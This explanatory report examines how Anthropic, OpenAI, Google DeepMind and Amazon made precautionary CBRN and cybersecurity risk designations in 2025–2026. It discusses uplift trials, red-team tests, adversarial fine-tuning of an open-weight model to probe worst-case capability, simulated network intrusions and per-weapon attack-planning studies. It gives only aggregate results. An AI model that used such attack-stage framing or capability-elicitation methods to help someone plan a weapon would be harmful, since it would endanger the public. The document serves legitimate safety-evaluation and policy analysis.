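These conclusions are compatible because they depend on different evidence. Claiming that Opus 4 is dangerous requires evidence that the model helps people get further towards a working weapon. Anthropic's policy allowed the model to stay under ASL-2 only if there was evidence that it was well below the threshold. The tests provided neither kind of evidence, so the model could not stay under ASL-2.

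### What Anthropic still did not know in 2026

Nine months later Anthropic had released several more capable models and was no closer to an answer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, the company wrote that it still had significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. The models did well on the tests, but Anthropic found it hard to translate this into how much they would help someone attempting a complex project over several months. It gave three reasons:

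- it does not know the characteristics and skill levels of the people who might attack;
- experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters;
- it has to rely on proxy tests.

By then Anthropic had stopped running the planning trial on its best models. It required ASL-3 for every model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, and reserved the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. The company therefore reported Opus 4's planning results for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

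Anthropic's reasons for being unsure do not explain why uncertainty should lead to stricter safeguards. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's co-founders, addressed this when Opus 4 came out. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he said the specific risk was that a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, could gain a far more destructive weapon. He said Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it was not sure it could rule this out, and that it was not claiming to know the model was risky.

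### Four explanations for a precautionary designation

Taken together, these statements suggest four possible explanations for any precautionary designation:

- The threat model is vague. People can agree on every test result and still disagree about the danger, because they have different attackers in mind.
- The measurement is weak. The developer knows what it wants to find out, but its tests are too small, too noisy or too far removed from the real task.
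- Experts dispute the facts. The developer has described the attacker and tested carefully, but nobody knows, for example, how often a novice with good instructions fails at the laboratory bench.
- The errors have unequal costs. The developer would rather protect a harmless model than leave a dangerous one unprotected.

Vagueness, weak measurement and factual disputes can leave a developer unsure whether its model is over the threshold. If wrongly leaving a model unprotected would be worse than protecting it unnecessarily, the developer has a reason to act before it knows. Suppose it would be 100 times worse, a ratio chosen only for illustration. To minimise expected harm, the developer should apply the safeguards whenever it puts the chance that the model is over the threshold above 1 in 101, or about 1%. A precautionary designation therefore usually needs both some uncertainty and a judgement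 about how bad each mistake would be.

Critics of broad labels mainly object to their vagueness, which is also the easiest of the four problems to fix because a developer can do much of the work at a desk. How much would more precise labels have helped with Opus 4?

### What a sharper threat model would have changed

The ASL-3 threshold described the baseline and the attackers' education, but not their money, equipment or laboratory experience. Anthropic must have had a more detailed account internally, because it derived the 2.8× limit from a threat analysis. It has not published the derivation, so outsiders cannot check whether the limit is sensible or which attacker it applies to.

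With a fuller threat model, Anthropic could have assessed each type of attacker separately. The trial is fairly reassuring about a novice with no laboratory, who would probably not notice the critical errors in the plans. A graduate who works in a laboratory might correct those errors, but the trial is weak evidence about that attacker because Anthropic describes the participants as novices. Separate assessments would have made the finding about the novice firmer and shown that there was no good measurement for the graduate. Anthropic might well have applied ASL-3 anyway, because it had not tested the graduate.

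Better wording would also not help Anthropic learn who is planning attacks. A developer can choose which attacker to test for and write that down, but finding out how many such people exist and how capable they are takes intelligence work. In its September 2025 post, Anthropic acknowledged that governments know more than it does about potential attackers' plans and intentions.

Anthropic judged Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 against the same threat model, with the same gaps, but gave only Opus 4 the precautionary designation. The models had different results, which suggests that vague wording was not decisive. It can't explain why the two decisions differed, though it may have made both harder to check.

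Weak measurement mattered more. If "±" is the standard deviation and the averages are accurate, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, rather than the 8 to 10 it had, to get a 95% range that excluded 2.8×. A sharper threat model would not have made the groups larger, though it could have improved the trial in other ways, such as by leading Anthropic to count workable plans instead of awarding partial credit, or to recruit people who resemble the attacker.

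The dispute about tacit knowledge would also have remained, at least for novices. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well on the practical tasks. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believe, but noted that the group was very small and the procedures fairly basic.

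If novices manage well in the laboratory with the internet alone, the model has less room to help them there. But good plans then become more dangerous, because fewer people would fail to carry them out. A precise threat model can specify a novice with no laboratory experience, but only laboratory studies with enough participants can show how far that novice would get. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study for this purpose.

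A better description of the attacker would not have changed how Anthropic weighed the harm of an attack against the downsides of safeguards either. In the *Risk Report*, it argued that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of a biological attack should be a high priority, and cited estimates that put the losses from COVID-19 in the trillions of dollars. It expected the safeguards to bring moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked questions from legitimate users. These downsides were so much smaller that a slight remaining doubt was enough to justify the safeguards. Anthropic also wanted to gain experience with the protections before it was certain it needed them.

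A precautionary designation can also prolong the uncertainty that prompted it. Once Anthropic had put Opus 4 and all comparable models under ASL-3, another planning trial on its best models was unlikely to change which safeguards they received, and Anthropic spent the money on testing weaker models. It had called the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 provisional in May 2025, but the uncertainty behind that decision remained in 2026. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said the model gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, and again expressed uncertainty.

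## Precautionary designations at OpenAI and Google

Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under extra safeguards, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web, runs code and works through long tasks for a user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High capability. It still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, which it had not done for any earlier release.

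In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had already said the company expected some successors of o3, the reasoning model it released that April, to reach High (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development*). He was more worried about models helping people reproduce threats that experts already know than about entirely new threats.

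In July OpenAI argued that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold for High, because earlier models were already "on the cusp" and each recent model was slightly better than the one before. The argument doesn't depend on any single score, which makes it hard to check from outside. Readers can't judge whether a model is on the cusp without knowing where the threshold lies on the tests, and OpenAI had not published that.

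### What the tests of ChatGPT agent found

OpenAI compared the model's results with human scores where it had them.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% on average | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA without answer options, 108 questions | Expert median 42%, consensus 54% | Highest of the models tested, but below both expert scores |
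| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | 80th percentile of experts 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two expert scores |
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a threat | Not given | Above 20% at every stage |

Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had beaten the virology baseline, so passing it was weak evidence that a model had reached the High capability level. Specialists from the company Signature Science also tried to get help designing novel threats, and rated none of their attempts Critical.

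In an independent test, eight staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. They gave it ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. A model no better than o3 would do that well roughly one time in twenty, so the gain is probably real. However, because SecureBio chose questions on which searching should help, the result doesn't show how much better ChatGPT agent was in general.

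Partway through the testing, ChatGPT agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of searches. Its scores on two of SecureBio's private tests then fell below o3's. SecureBio attributed the drop to an apparent change in how the product worked, so those scores probably understate what the model could do.

OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They thought the main danger was a resourceful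 novice who was willing to persist.

The experts therefore saw the largest uplift in people with more training than the novice described in OpenAI's High threshold. An average over all users would not have shown this, as in the invented example of the novice and the biologist.

### The threat model OpenAI published

OpenAI included a summary of its biological threat model in the same card. It describes two ways in which someone could use its models to cause harm:

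- a novice gets help to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it;
- an expert gets direct help to create, modify and deploy a known biological threat.

The High threshold covers only help to novices, and the Critical threshold covers help to experts only if they are developing a novel threat. Neither threshold therefore covers help to an expert working on a known threat, even though OpenAI's own advisers identified this as a concern. Under the 2023 policy, such help would have been rated medium, the rating o1-preview received. OpenAI says that before launch it built safeguards against helping both novices and experts working on known threats, so its protections cover more than the threshold that triggered them.

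To choose the safeguards, OpenAI and outside experts mapped how different attackers might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus. They marked a step as critical if failure there would stop or badly delay an attacker, if several types of attacker would need it, and if an AI model could be central to it. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, which would give OpenAI time to notice.

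This work specifies most of what a threat model needs. But OpenAI did not publish the list of critical steps or arrange its test results by step, so readers can't tell whether ProtocolQA, on which the model still trailed the experts, corresponds to a step that would hold an attacker back. The threat model appears in the card's section on safeguards, where it guided decisions about what to block, but its influence on the High designation is much harder to see.

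OpenAI's staff relied more on the unequal consequences of error than on the other three explanations for a precautionary designation: a vague threat model, weak measurement and disputed facts. Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, said that he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends the decision to other developers as good practice because OpenAI acted without definitive evidence.

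OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of conversations. The system caught 84% of the content it was supposed to block, and about 35% of what it flagged did not belong in the blocked categories. That share could be quite different in ordinary use, but some legitimate biologists would certainly lose answers they needed. OpenAI accepted this and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers.

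### GPT-5 scored about the same as o3

Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning version as High too. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated that the company had no definitive evidence and said the model "remains on the cusp". It gave a new reason for the designation, "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio's results show why OpenAI could not point to a jump in capability. Each model score below is an average of ten runs.

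| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | Not given |

OpenAI's own tests had similar results. o3 still had the highest score on the Gryphon test, and ChatGPT agent had the highest on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also added TroubleshootingBench, in which the model must find errors in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. GPT-5 scored highest on it, one percentage point above o3. OpenAI did publish an indicative threshold for this test, which was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve.

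OpenAI had released o3 with a designation below High. Any vagueness in the threshold, the weaknesses of the tests and the disputes about tacit knowledge applied equally to o3 and GPT-5, so they cannot explain why the two models received different designations. By contrast, Anthropic could at least point to different scores for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

A better explanation is that precaution had become easier. OpenAI had already built the monitoring system for ChatGPT agent and reused it for GPT-5. Extending existing filters to one more model took much less work than building them. Waiting for proof would also have risked a later update crossing the threshold before the safeguards were ready. This is a reasonable way to run a company, but it makes the High designation weak evidence of what GPT-5 itself could do for an attacker.

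### gpt-oss and the missing definition of "High"

In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI cannot monitor people who use the model on their own computers, and a determined user can remove its safety training. The company therefore had to consider what an attacker could turn the model into.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as an attacker. They trained gpt-oss further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, to make it as capable as possible. The retrained model still did worse than o3. It was slightly better in biology than other open-weight models, but did not substantially advance the capabilities already available.

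According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed these experiments and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. OpenAI also reported that the original model stayed below the indicative thresholds in every category the company tracks.

The argument is that the retrained gpt-oss must be below High because it is weaker than o3, which is below High. This works only if o3 really was below the threshold, and by then OpenAI was describing models at about o3's level as on the cusp of reaching it.

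METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR (2025) rated six of the 17 as highly urgent and considered OpenAI's response complete on all of these except a request for clear criteria for calling a model High.

METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the only exception, so it seemed to matter a great deal to the decision. OpenAI first reported that o3 scored 43% on it, one point above the median expert, then lowered the score after removing cases in which the model might have found answers online. With 108 questions, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so the test could not reliably show whether o3 was above or below the median expert.

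OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Setting thresholds in advance prevents a developer from moving them after seeing the results, but outsiders can confirm this only if they can see the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft. It said its conclusions had not changed.

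METR also asked OpenAI to specify the computing power, machine-learning skill and data that a poorly resourced attacker would have for retraining. OpenAI did so in the published paper, and this made the threat model more precise. METR notes that the definition still leaves out, for example, a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result for anyone to use.

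Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was less confident than OpenAI that both models fell below High. He put the chance that they would in retrospect fit the description of High at about 25% for gpt-oss and 35% for o3. He thought OpenAI's tests showed fairly convincingly that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open-weight models, but he didn't think they ruled out High. He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to save lives on balance in the long run.

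These percentages combine uncertainty about facts, such as how many novices would succeed with the model's help, with uncertainty about where High begins. Even a perfect study of the facts would not resolve the second, because OpenAI's threshold does not specify what share of novices a model must help or whether they have a laboratory. A vague definition is therefore a much more serious problem for o3 and gpt-oss than it was for Opus 4.

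The consequences of a mistake also differ for an open-weight model. Treating ChatGPT agent as High meant adding filters and monitoring. For gpt-oss it would probably have meant keeping the weights private, because safeguards on a downloaded model are easy to remove. That is a much bigger restriction, so the developer has a reason to demand stronger evidence of danger before imposing it. But OpenAI can't recall a model once people have copied it, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence. OpenAI did not publish how it weighed these two considerations.

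OpenAI argued that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. This is relevant to whether the release would make the world more dangerous, but not to whether gpt-oss meets the High threshold, because OpenAI defines that threshold relative to the tools available in 2021.

### Google's early-warning alert threshold

Google DeepMind faced the same uncertainty that August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google's capability threshold for these weapons, CBRN uplift level 1, was worded differently at the time. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

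Google's alert threshold flags a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. Such a model may still be well below the capability threshold, so Google has to investigate further before it can decide whether the model has reached it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. It did not name the scenarios or stages, and Google withheld the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". Readers therefore can't tell whether the finding concerned a virus, a chemical or radioactive material. Google had not yet determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold, so it released Deep Think with additional safeguards as a precaution.

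Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests in the model card. However, Google considers the knowledge in such tests necessary but not sufficient for an attack, and it gave more weight to the judgments of eight internal and seven external experts. The experts worked through specific scenarios as an attacker with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They expected substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of an attack, but their estimates of an attacker's chance of success without the model varied.

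A vague threat model was probably not the main problem at Google, because the experts had concrete scenarios to work with. They gave different estimates of how often an unaided attacker would succeed, which indicates a dispute about facts. If one expert puts that rate at one in a thousand and another at one in twenty, they can agree that the model doubles it and still disagree about how many more attacks would succeed. Google published neither the individual estimates nor the score that triggers an alert.

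Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that subsequent analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think was below the capability threshold. The report does not present that analysis. A provisional designation can therefore end with a finding that the model was below the threshold, which had not happened for Opus 4.

By then Google had also changed the basis of CBRN uplift level 1 from how much a model increased an attacker's ability to how much additional harm to expect, which depends on the chance of an attack and on its size. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, issued on 22 September 2025, introduced the wording about "reference scenarios" and "severe scale" that the level still had in 2026.

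The two measures can rank the same scenarios differently. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 1% to 3%, which adds 20 expected deaths a year. Raising the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 0.01% to 0.02% would add 100. The first attack becomes three times as likely and the second only twice as likely, but the second scenario adds five times as many expected deaths. Google admits that its estimates of this kind are highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

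Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold for CBRN. It scored notably higher than Deep Think on the Cloning Scenarios test and showed no significant difference on the Virology Capabilities Test. The newer model thus got the milder result, though neither test suggests that it knew less biology. Google says the updated framework fits real-world harm better, and that may well be true. But because the name "CBRN uplift level 1" stayed the same, readers comparing the two reports can't tell a change in the models from a change in the threshold.

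Google had other evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold. Experts compared its answers with what they could find on the web and found that it mainly saved time. Outside testers in biology and chemistry thought it could save time for people with technical training, but was of minimal use to those with less training and sometimes made things worse for them. This agrees with the view of OpenAI's seven experts, and trained users again gain most. Google's threshold specifies an attacker's resources but not their skill, so it is unclear whether the result for trained or less trained users should count.

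Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro under what it called a precautionary approach, although the model had reached neither CBRN threshold. It also makes precautionary designations when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, after allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the lower level Google added in April 2026 also calls for proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

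### Cybersecurity, where testers can run the attack

Tests in cybersecurity are much closer to the real task than most tests in biology, because evaluators can let a model break into a computer network built for the test but can't let it help someone release a virus.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5 models on five simulated networks, with 30 attempts per model on each. The main reasoning model broke into none of them without hints. A smaller version completed one of the easier scenarios twice, probably because it tended to work for longer. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, set 36 further challenges. GPT-5 solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs specified who would benefit, concluding that the model would give limited assistance to "a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". OpenAI kept GPT-5 below High in this category.

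Outsiders can also follow more of Google's cyber threat model. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases, and asked specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. Google DeepMind then published the scores behind its conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold but not the capability threshold. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set.

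Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered that alert earlier in 2025. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) introduced a still more capable model. The card's cyber passage, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, again places the model above the alert threshold and below the capability threshold. An alert that stays on through several generations of models no longer shows how close the latest one is to the capability threshold.

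OpenAI also continued to take precautions after its tests improved. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not exclude that level. The main reason again seems to have been that underestimating the risk would be worse than overestimating it. In August OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical for GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, and in September it classified Astra as Critical. It was still using the same framework, so a clearer definition does not explain the change. The earlier doubt about Astra more likely came from incomplete evidence and a judgement that it was safer to act before the evidence was complete.

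The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, specifies the task in more detail. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a network. Evaluators can see how many steps a model completes and where it stops, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what the model did. A ProtocolQA score does not measure progress through an attack in this way, because nobody has established how many such problems an attacker would have to solve.

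Even a model that completes all 32 steps has attacked only one network. The result doesn't show how many real organisations have similar weaknesses, whether their security staff would notice an intruder partway through, or who would gain from using the model. It might let a criminal with no experience attempt something entirely new but save a skilled team only a few days. To find out, AISI would need to have both novices and skilled attackers try the same attack with and without the model, and to estimate the damage a successful attack on a real network would do.

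## Four kinds of weapon under one label

The label "CBRN" covers four kinds of weapon, but most of the tests behind the decisions on o1-preview, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent concerned biology. In July 2026 researchers published a trial that covered each kind separately. They confirmed a material benefit from the AI model only for radiological weapons, which expose people to radiation without a nuclear explosion, so a developer that tested only biology would have missed it.

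*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method and a trial of it. Seven of the eleven authors did the work at Amazon, which develops the Nova models. The other four are from Nemesys Insights, which Amazon also uses as an outside tester. The team tested an unreleased model that the paper doesn't name and that participants knew only as "FarSite".

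### Three parts of one threshold

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a single CBRN threshold based on "material uplift" beyond what public research and existing tools provide. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues split this into three parts that researchers can define before a trial.

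The trial defined non-experts differently for nuclear weapons than for the other three kinds. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons there was no minimum, and the maximum was two courses in nuclear science. The researchers set the minimum because complete beginners could not act on the model's advice. They excluded people with more training because those people can already plan an attack, and most safety policies focus on whether a model gives new people that ability. The trial therefore left out the graduates and semi-experienced researchers who, according to OpenAI's outside experts, gain most from a model.

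The study also set which threats were in scope. Each participant received a weapon agent, a target, a budget and a one-page profile of the attacker. For three of the four weapons, the attacker was a lone person with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. Participants had to plan each stage, from acquiring resources to evading the authorities.

In the nuclear scenario, by contrast, a smuggler with $75,000 had to obtain enough material for one weapon and move it across a border. Nobody had to plan how to build or use a bomb, so the result doesn't show whether the model would help with that.

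The baseline for estimating material uplift was the internet with an ordinary search engine. Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift (help in writing a plan from scratch) from revisionist uplift (help in improving an existing plan). A model might be good at spotting mistakes in a plan but not much use to someone who has no idea where to start.

### How the trial worked

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. After checking their backgrounds, the team ended up with 527 usable participants, although the group sizes in the paper add up to 531. For each kind of weapon there were three groups, most of them with about 45 people:

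- a crossover group, which wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another;
- a control group, which wrote a plan without the model;
- a treatment group, which wrote a plan with the model from the start.

The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model, and revisionist uplift by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after revision.

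Some of the improvement in the revisionist comparison could come from extra time. The crossover group had six hours for the original plan and another four for the revision, but no group revised its plans without the model. The generative comparison does not have this problem, since both sides had one six-hour session.

Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model, after facilitators removed any remarks that would have revealed it. Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Operational experts, with backgrounds in areas such as terrorism research, intelligence or policing, judged whether the attacker could carry out the non-scientific work and avoid being caught. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and cause the intended casualties. Each plan received four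 to six evaluations, with extra graders when the experts disagreed widely.

An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested and was at least 10% of the scale, for example 10 percentage points on a chance of success. One measure was enough, but it had to meet both conditions for generative uplift and again for revisionist uplift.

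This rule is demanding. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did little to improve existing ones would not count as providing material uplift, even though a novice attacker might need only help writing a new plan. A model could therefore make a difference in this trial and still be found to provide "no material uplift".

### What the trial found

Gupta and colleagues added three criteria: how often experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level, how often the model gave technical instructions at all, and how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed. They would conclude that a model provided uplift only if it met every criterion. The table shows the required levels in brackets.

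| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans made with the model | 90 | 94 | 78 | 91 |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert-level instruction (10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Technical instruction (70%) | 97.8% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Chance of delivering the weapon or material | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not part of the scenario |

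The model met the two instruction criteria in all four cases, so they did little to distinguish between the weapons. The researchers detected technical instruction by searching conversations for keywords such as "procedure" and units of measurement, which explains why nearly every conversation qualified. The verdict depended on material uplift and the estimated chances of success.

The researchers report significant generative uplift on the technical measures for radiological weapons. For chemical weapons, they found no technical uplift, but the model's help with the operational side of existing plans came close to the material level. Biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. In at least one of the four fields, generative and revisionist uplift changed significantly in opposite directions, so testing only one kind of uplift would have been misleading.

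The required chances of success come mostly from historical records of attacks and differ widely between weapons. Of 387 chemical plots by non-state actors, 214 ended with someone using the agent, so the required chance of delivery was 55%. Only 3 of 42 radiological plots ended in use, so the requirement was 7%. The radiological plans, at 23%, would have fallen short of the requirements for both chemical and biological weapons. Under the radiological requirements, the chemical plans would have met both, and the biological plans would have met or barely exceeded them. The overall verdict therefore depends on these figures, though the finding of material uplift does not.

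The researchers also compared each requirement with the lower of the two panels' average estimates. For biological weapons, the technical experts put the chance of delivery at 7% and the operational experts put it at 25%. Their estimates for mass casualties were 2.6% and about 20%. If the researchers had used the operational experts' figures, the biological plans would have exceeded the casualty requirement and come within about one percentage point of the delivery requirement. The scenario was precise, so a vague threat model can't explain this gap. Either the experts disagreed about the facts, or each panel gave too little weight to the obstacles outside its own field.

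### How the results disappear into an overall rating

In January 2026 Amazon had reported a similar pattern for one of its own models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Nemesys Insights with nearly 800 participants. The study concluded that the model "remains below the overall CBRN threshold", but found meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks. The two papers may describe related work, but the participant numbers differ and only the January paper names its model.

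Krishna and colleagues do not explain how they combined four results into one rating. Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that crossed the threshold for any of the four kinds should cross it overall. In the July paper, Gupta and colleagues summarize their result as below the threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological weapons, although the radiological result met all their criteria. Someone who read only the overall rating would not learn about the radiological result, the only one that called for action.

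Krishna and colleagues list Amazon's automated tests, which cover biological and chemical knowledge, laboratory procedures, virology and the recognition of chemicals from images. None covers radiological or nuclear weapons, so the evidence of radiological uplift came entirely from the human study.

Separate results also made it easier for the developers to respond. After the July trial, they trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological weaknesses and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the tests, but they do not give the new scores.

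### Better plans and completed attacks

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, five months before the July paper, Anthropic replaced "CBRN" with "CB", for chemical and biological. It argued that knowledge can do much more to speed up the development of these weapons, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". Anthropic described chemical and biological weapons as its focus "for the time being" and said it was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

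In the July trial, Amazon's researchers measured how much a model improves a written plan, while Anthropic was judging how much AI adds to the chance of a completed attack. The trial's results therefore do not necessarily show a danger in the field that Anthropic had set aside.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 30% for attackers who already have the materials, but doesn't help anyone get them. If 1% of attackers can get the materials, the overall chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If half can, it rises from 5% to 15%. The model helps attackers who have the materials equally in both cases, but the increase in completed attacks is 50 times larger in the second.

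This difference is especially important in the July trial because experts scoring a stage had to assume that all the earlier stages had succeeded. A better account of a late stage therefore earned full credit even if the attacker would probably never have obtained the radioactive material. One measure could be enough for a finding of material uplift, so that finding is compatible with Anthropic's view that access to materials is the main obstacle.

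The experts' estimates for whole plans are harder to reconcile with that view, because they were supposed to cover every stage. The experts gave radiological plans a 23% chance of delivery, higher than for the other two weapons and more than three times the historical rate. If that figure is right, obtaining material is less of an obstacle than Anthropic believes.

There is reason to doubt it, however, because nobody carried out any of the plans and the estimates fit the historical record poorly in other respects. The experts gave chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and also an 11% chance of mass casualties, which implies that almost every attack that delivered the weapon would harm 100 people. In the record, only 11 of the 214 attacks that used a chemical agent, or about 5%, harmed that many.

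Evidence on access to materials is also limited. Gupta and colleagues cite 23 known cases in which someone stole or diverted high-threat nuclear material, and authorities recovered it in 19 of them. That supports Anthropic's point about nuclear weapons, but the count excludes thefts that went unnoticed and the more common materials a radiological attacker might use.

Anthropic and Amazon's researchers also focused on different amounts of harm. The minimum in the July trial was 100 casualties, including in the biological scenario, while Anthropic gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. A developer could accept every result of the trial and still spend most of its effort on pandemics, because they could kill far more people.

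### Does chemistry need its own tests?

Anthropic's narrower label still combines chemical and biological weapons, and its tests mainly cover biological ones. Its *Risk Report* summarizes five types of evidence about its models' capabilities for both kinds of weapon, and all five concern biology. OpenAI also relies on biological tests for both.

Anthropic ranks chemical weapons lower than biological ones because it thinks they are less likely to cause a catastrophe of comparable size that could be attributed to AI. To reach that scale, attackers would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them. A biological attack might give little warning, and AI could remove barriers of knowledge and skill. Anthropic developed these views with outside experts, including Deloitte and SecureBio, and says it will continue to examine chemical threats.

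By August 2026 critics were arguing that chemistry needs separate tests, designed with the help of chemists. Unlike a pathogen, a chemical generally cannot multiply after release, so the harm is limited by how much someone makes and releases. Scaling up production from laboratory quantities therefore matters more than it does for a contagious pathogen. Planning a synthesis, improving it and working out why it failed also require knowledge that virology questions do not test, so a model could be poor at virology and still be good at these tasks.

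Existing chemistry tests do not fully measure how much a model would help an attacker. The 2026 commentary *Mind the Chemical Gap* reviews several of them, including one with more than 30,000 prompts, and concludes that they all test whether a model knows, reasons about or refuses to discuss dangerous chemistry. Such tests can show that a model recognizes a toxic substance, but not that it could help a particular attacker produce it in quantity. The commentary mainly calls for tests of whether AI can help analysts detect a secret weapons programme, which would be useful to governments but would not measure uplift for attackers.

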